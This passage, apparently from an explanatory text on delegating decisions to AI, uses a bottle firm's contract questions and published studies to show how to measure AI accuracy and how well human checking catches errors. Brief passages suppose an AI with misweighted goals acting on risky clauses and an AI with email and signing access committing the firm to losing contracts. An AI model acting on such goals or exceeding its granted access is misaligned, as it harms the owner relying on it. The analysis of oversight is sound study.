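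The bottle firm's owner could delegate in the same limited way to an AI with the wrong goals, such as one that treats a wrong decision as a loss of 100 units instead of 400. It would act on any answer with a probability above 0.5, while she would require at least 0.8. On ordinary clauses, where its answers are right 98% of the time, both would act, so the difference in goals has no effect. On unusual clauses, where its answers are right 58% of the time, it would act and lose her 111 units on average. A rule that lets it decide only ordinary clauses gives her the full average gain of 89 units on each.

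Delegation can also change which decisions arise. Herrmann and colleagues call the range of options open to an agent its reach. In their example, Alice can open any of three boxes and would earn an average of 0.67 per box by leaving the bad one shut. Bob has the same beliefs and goals but can open two more boxes, both good, and would average 1.9 per box. Alice should delegate to Bob even if he keeps up to about 1.2 per box for himself.

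Giving an AI more access can also do harm. If it can only read the supply contract, the worst it can do is give the owner a wrong answer about it. If she also lets it send email and sign agreements, it may find customers she would have missed, but it can also commit the firm to contracts that lose far more than the 400 units on which she based her rule.

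## Measuring accuracy and verification effectiveness

The owner's rule of letting the AI decide only ordinary clauses depends on her estimate that it gets 98% of them right. She can estimate that figure, as well as h, d and f, by testing the tool, the lawyer and the verifier on old cases.

### A test on past cases

1. Collect past cases with known answers, such as contract questions that a settlement or a judgment later resolved. They should be a random sample of the kind of case the AI will handle. If only the hardest disputes reach a court, a sample of court cases will make the AI look worse than it is. Remove anything from the files that gives away the result.
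2. Give the AI each case as it would arrive in practice, and have the expert answer the same cases without seeing the AI's answers. Otherwise one of them might just get an easier sample. Using the same cases also shows how often the expert is right when the AI is wrong, which affects the fallback value.
3. Give the verifier a mixture of correct outputs and outputs with known errors, without telling him which are which. The shares of wrong and correct outputs he rejects are d and f.
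4. Time each check, from opening the file to giving a verdict. This gives c_V.
5. Repeat the test when the model, the instructions or the verifier changes.

The best errors to plant are the AI's own mistakes from step 2. If there are too few, a model can write more. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked a model for "plausible but incorrect answers" about news articles, then edited them to match the correct answers in format and level of detail. A verifier who finds an error in every third answer may read more carefully than usual, so at least part of the test should contain a realistic share of errors.

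It also helps to record the verifier's own answer before he sees the AI's, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a mistake in his final decision came from the AI. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) uses seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then made a final decision.

People also change how they use an AI over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year.

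That fall in the rejection rate could be good or bad. Suppose 90% of the flags are correct, and the radiologists begin by rejecting every false flag and 22% of the correct ones, or about 30% of all flags. Their rejection rate would fall to about 12% if they still rejected every false flag but only 2% of the correct ones. It would also fall to about 12% if they rejected only 20% of the false flags and 11% of the correct ones. A hospital that records only how often its staff agree with the AI can't tell which of these changes happened.

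At £500 each, 100 test checks by the retired manager would cost £50,000, as much as his checks gain the firm over 26 real cases. The lawyer would charge £300,000 to answer 100 old questions, but the owner could instead score advice she has already paid for. A test this large makes sense for a company with hundreds of similar decisions, or for a trade association that shares the results with its members. A firm with a few contracts a year has to use figures from published tests and allow for large errors in them.

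### How many cases are enough

Suppose the AI makes 6 errors in 200 test cases, an observed error rate of 3%. That is just above the 2.9% boundary between acting on its answers unchecked and checking them. The 95% interval, a range of true error rates reasonably compatible with this result, runs from about 1% to 6%, so the test can't show whether the AI's true error rate is above or below the boundary.

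The table gives the intervals for four possible results, and the best option within each when the retired manager is available.

| Correct answers | 95% interval for a | Best option in that range |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 0.78–0.97 | checked AI, except at the very bottom |
| 180 of 200 | 0.85–0.94 | checked AI |
| 194 of 200 | 0.936–0.989 | checked or unchecked AI |
| 200 of 200 | 0.98–1 | unchecked AI |

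Fifty cases can be enough to choose checked AI because it is the best option over a wide range of AI accuracy, from 0.799 to 0.971. If nobody is available to check, even 200 cases may not settle the choice between the lawyer and unchecked AI. If the AI answers 180 of them correctly, the 0.892 threshold falls in the middle of the interval for its accuracy.

What should the owner do after 6 errors in 200? With an error rate of e, the verification gain is

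269.75e − 7.75.

Each check loses the firm 4.8 units if the true error rate, e, is 1.1%, and gains it 9.5 units if e is 6.4%. Because the gain rises linearly with e, the owner needs only her average estimate of e to decide. If she considered every error rate equally likely before the test, that average is now 7/202, or 3.5%, and the expected gain is 1.6 units per check. She should therefore have the answers checked, although the expected gain is small.

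Narrowing the interval to one percentage point on either side would take about 1,100 cases, which is rarely worth the effort when the two options are this close.

An owner who wants strong evidence before she stops checking needs about 103 correct answers in a row, which an AI with a 2.9% error rate would produce only 5% of the time. The cases must also be reasonably independent. Ten questions about each of 20 contracts provide less information than one question about each of 200, because one badly drafted contract could cause several errors.

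Comparing the AI with the lawyer also takes a large sample. Suppose they answer the same 200 cases, the AI gets 180 right and the lawyer 190, and their errors are independent. The lawyer's lead is then 5 percentage points, plus or minus about 5. The lawyer is worth the extra fee only if the lead is more than 5.8 points, so this test is too small to tell.

### Why d is harder to measure than a

Every test case helps estimate a, but only cases where the AI errs help estimate d. If the AI makes 6 errors in 200 cases and the verifier catches 4 of them, the 95% interval for d is 22% to 96%, which includes nearly every verifier worth considering. At an error rate of 3%, the owner would need over 3,000 outputs to collect 100 natural errors. Somebody would also have to recheck every output the verifier accepted to find the errors he missed.

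Planting errors avoids this. If the verifier catches 60 of 100 planted errors, the interval for d is 50% to 70%. If he also rejects 10 of 200 correct answers, the interval for f is 2% to 9%. The precision needed depends on the AI's accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.90, a check like the manager's is the best option if d is above 0.17, so the result clearly supports using it. At 0.97, d has to be at least 0.57, which is inside the interval, so the result is inconclusive again.

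Planted errors may also be easier for the verifier to spot than real ones, because he may share some of the AI's blind spots. If he catches 60% of the planted errors but only 2 of the AI's 10 real ones, the owner should lower her estimate of d, even though 10 errors is a small sample.

### One clinician and 38 X-rays

Huang and colleagues show how little a small sample can say about d. Their estimate of 9.3% for one clinician comes from 38 cases, in which a reading counted as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions in the data. The clinician alone got 17 cases right (0.447), the AI 14 (0.368), and the clinician with the AI's output 15 (0.395), which gives

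d = (0.395 − 0.368) / [(1 − 0.368) × 0.447] = 0.093.

This estimate depends on a difference of one correct case, 15 versus 14. It would have been zero with 14 correct cases instead of 15, and 0.186 with 16.

The model assumes that the clinician never overruled a correct reading. If that holds for these 38 cases, the clinician corrected one of the AI's 24 errors, a share with a 95% interval of 0.1% to 21%. Because the clinician doesn't get every case right after noticing an error, d is that share divided by 0.447, so its interval runs from almost zero to 47%. Allowing for false rejections would widen this interval further.

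The time saving is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues give 172.5 seconds per case for the clinician alone and 116.8 with the AI, but the second figure is an estimate. The recorded time was longer with the AI than without it. They reasoned that part of this time went on reading the AI's output and entering answers, and subtracted an allowance for it. The saving of almost a minute per case depends on this adjustment, and the clinician was less accurate with the AI either way.

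The recorded time is the better measure for an employer whose staff will have to use the same interface. If a new interface could remove the typing, the employer should time reading and typing separately instead of estimating one from the other.

Huang and colleagues present the example as a way to connect data to their model, not as a test of it. They calculate that raising the AI's accuracy from 0.368 to 0.432 would bring this clinician up to a higher standard. But with 38 cases, the 95% interval for the AI's current accuracy is about 0.22 to 0.54, so the AI may already be that accurate.

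### What happened when people used AI output

The clinician's readings come from a much larger experiment. According to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data, 227 radiologists assessed 324 chest X-rays, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. In one of the three designs, 159 radiologists each read 60 different cases, 15 under each of these four conditions.

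*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that the clinical history improved the radiologists' performance but the AI's predictions didn't, on average. Yet the AI alone did better than about three quarters of the radiologists, Moehring told Krass in an interview (*Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, 2025). The AI's predictions helped when it was confident, particularly that a patient was healthy, but made radiologists less accurate when it was uncertain. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen on the same X-ray.

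The radiologists gave probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting an answer, so the results don't provide d or f. But since the AI's help didn't make them more accurate on average, most of them would probably have done better to leave its assessments unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should give most cases to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

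The AI was a classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays, not a current language model, so its lead over the radiologists is weak evidence of how newer tools would perform. The double counting is more likely to persist with newer tools because it comes from how people combine evidence.

#### Studies from before current models

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 (The Living Library). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone.

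*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out two patterns in the review. People and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone when the AI outperformed people, and better when it didn't. They also tended to do worse on decisions but better on tasks such as writing.

The earlier rule for d/f predicts the first pattern, since checking can lower accuracy only when the AI is more accurate than the person who replaces its rejected answers.

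All these experiments predate current models, so the average loss is mainly of historical interest. If the first pattern still holds, human checking may lower accuracy more often now, because AI outperforms people on more tasks. But the review sets a high standard, since a person with AI might do worse than the AI alone but much better than the person alone. That is an improvement for someone who isn't allowed to use unchecked AI.

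*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that the results were also poor because experiments often made it hard for people to learn how to work with the AI. It calls for studies that test such learning directly.

#### Experts in a quiz tournament

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed people who could learn from using AI agents repeatedly. In 24 quiz matches, 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI agents. On the questions the team answered together, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw two agents' answers, explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

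The players' first answer was right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen agent's answer 59.4%, and the final answer 81.7%. When agents disagreed, the players picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end.

When the agents contradicted a team that was right, the team gave up its answer in 8 of 62 cases, so d, the share of the agents' errors that the team caught, was about 0.87. But in about half of all cases, the team had no answer or wasn't confident in one. In those cases it adopted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time, although the AI was correct only 73.4% of the time. Even if every answer the team rejected was wrong, d was at most 0.037/0.266, or 0.14.

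Players who knew the answer were therefore good verifiers, and the others accepted almost everything. The others may have done so partly because a wrong answer was penalized no more than a blank one, so an unsure team had nothing to gain from rejecting a guess. People might be more careful at the bottle firm, where a wrong answer costs 400 units. If they weren't, a check with d = 0.14 and f = 0.01 would gain only 0.7 units at an AI accuracy of 0.90. The owner should choose a verifier who could probably have answered the question himself.

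When the team's first answer was wrong and an agent had the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer only 3.9% of the time overall. This false rejection rate rose to 64.5% (20 of 31 cases) when the other agent agreed with the team's wrong answer. A second AI that agrees with a verifier's mistake can therefore make the verifier less likely to correct it.

These rates are approximate, because the counts behind them add up to more than the 1,440 decisions in the study. Gor and colleagues report slightly lower rates in the published version, including 3.7% instead of 3.9% and 60.7% instead of 64.5%. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the question writers targeted their weaknesses. Current models would answer more of the questions correctly, but the remaining errors might be harder for players to recognise.

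#### When explanations hide errors

An explanation helps a verifier if it lets them confirm the answer faster than they could work it out themselves. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) gives the example of a maze. If an AI draws a path through the maze, anyone can check it by following it. If the path runs into a wall, the AI has made a mistake, but there could still be another way through. A list of the features that influenced the AI's answer would not let the verifier confirm that answer.

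Fok's review lists 29 experiments. In five of them, the explanations let people verify the answer, and in all five, people working with AI did better than either people or AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, the AI's answer and confidence score were enough without an explanation.

Irons and colleagues tested what information to show people who are checking AI answers. They asked 162 people to judge 15 AI answers about three news articles on threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation written by an AI.

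The overall accuracy of the three groups was similar, at 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%, but they accepted very different shares of the answers: 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5%. Those figures are enough to estimate d and f, because

accuracy = 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3d

acceptance = 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3(1 − d).

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d, and substituting d into either equation gives f. The last two columns of the table show the results applied to the bottle firm, before subtracting the cost of the check.

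| What people saw | Seconds per answer | d | f | Gain at a = 0.90 | Gain at a = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 28.3 | −1.7 |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 28.0 | −5.1 |
| AI explanation | 25 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 17.1 | 0.8 |

People with the AI explanation missed about 60% of the wrong answers, while people with the full article missed about 25%. The group with the explanation also trusted the AI more. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the explanations would leave the bottle firm about 11 units worse off per case.

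If the AI is right 99% of the time, however, the explanations would be the best of the three, because people who saw them rejected so few correct answers. The groups score about 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 on signal detection theory's usual measure of how well people tell two things apart. The explanations seem to have made people more willing to accept the AI's answers and only slightly worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

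The experiment may overstate the harm of AI explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but instructed that AI to justify the answer. An AI that looked for mistakes, or quoted the sentence that settles the question, might help people catch more mistakes. The participants were also paid online volunteers, not professionals, and the explanations came from a small open model. A stronger model could explain correct answers better, but could also defend wrong ones more convincingly.

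The groups differed most on summaries and lists, and only slightly on simple facts such as where a study took place. So when a question is about how several clauses fit together, the owner should give the manager the whole contract, even though the manager will take longer to read it.

### Mistaken beliefs about what an AI will do

Without a test, the owner has to guess how the AI will behave. A wrong guess matters only if it changes her choice. If she believes the AI is right 95% of the time and the true figure is 85%, she should have its answers checked either way. But if she believes it is right 98% of the time and the true figure is 90%, she will skip a check worth 19.2 units.

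People also misjudge what an AI will choose when there is no single correct answer. For *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) ran an online experiment with 300 people in January 2025. The participants made nine choices about risk, waiting for money, sharing money and playing simple games. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions. The table shows average results for four of the choices.

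| Problem | People's choice | Their prediction for the AI | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling it | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Amount bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times as much | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Amount given to a stranger out of 300 | 80 | 90 | 143 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. The AI was more cautious than people on the first bet and bolder on the second, so users couldn't have corrected for the difference by assuming AI is always cautious.

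Individuals also expected the AI's choices to resemble their own. For every 10 more tokens a person bet on the first problem, they predicted the AI would bet nearly 4 more. People who had used AI more often were no better at predicting its choices. In a second experiment, people projected their own preferences onto other humans to a similar degree, but their average predictions were more accurate.

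He and colleagues use a model to show how such beliefs can lead people to delegate too much. A user can study a problem at some cost, choose a default action with an expected loss of 1, or delegate to an AI. The loss from delegating is the square of the gap between the AI's action and the one she would want.

Suppose the gap is always 2.1, but she thinks it is half that. She expects delegating to lose 1.05², or 1.10, so she never does it. Then a better AI reduces the gap to 1.9. She now expects to lose only 0.90, so she delegates whenever the effort of studying the problem would outweigh that loss. She actually loses 1.9², or 3.61, each time she delegates, so the better AI leaves her worse off. Someone with more unusual preferences can do better than her, because they are less likely to believe that the AI shares their preferences.

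GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer models may make choices closer to what people expect. He et al. think people's tendency to project their own preferences onto the AI is more likely to last, because users' preferences differ and one AI can't match them all.

The bottle firm risks assuming that the AI is as cautious as the owner. If the AI gives wrong decisions less weight than she does, it may recommend acting on unusual clauses where she would do nothing.

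Watching a tool's results can correct such beliefs, but often slowly. In the quiz matches, agents could answer some questions without their team's approval, and teams could silence an agent that kept getting these questions wrong. Eight of the nine teams gained points by silencing agents, but 73% of the decisions to do so came later than they should have.

The owner can find out sooner by using old cases. For each one, she can write down what she expects the AI to recommend, including whether to do nothing, then compare that with its actual recommendation. She should include some doubtful cases, because a cautious AI and a reckless one will give the same advice on clear ones.
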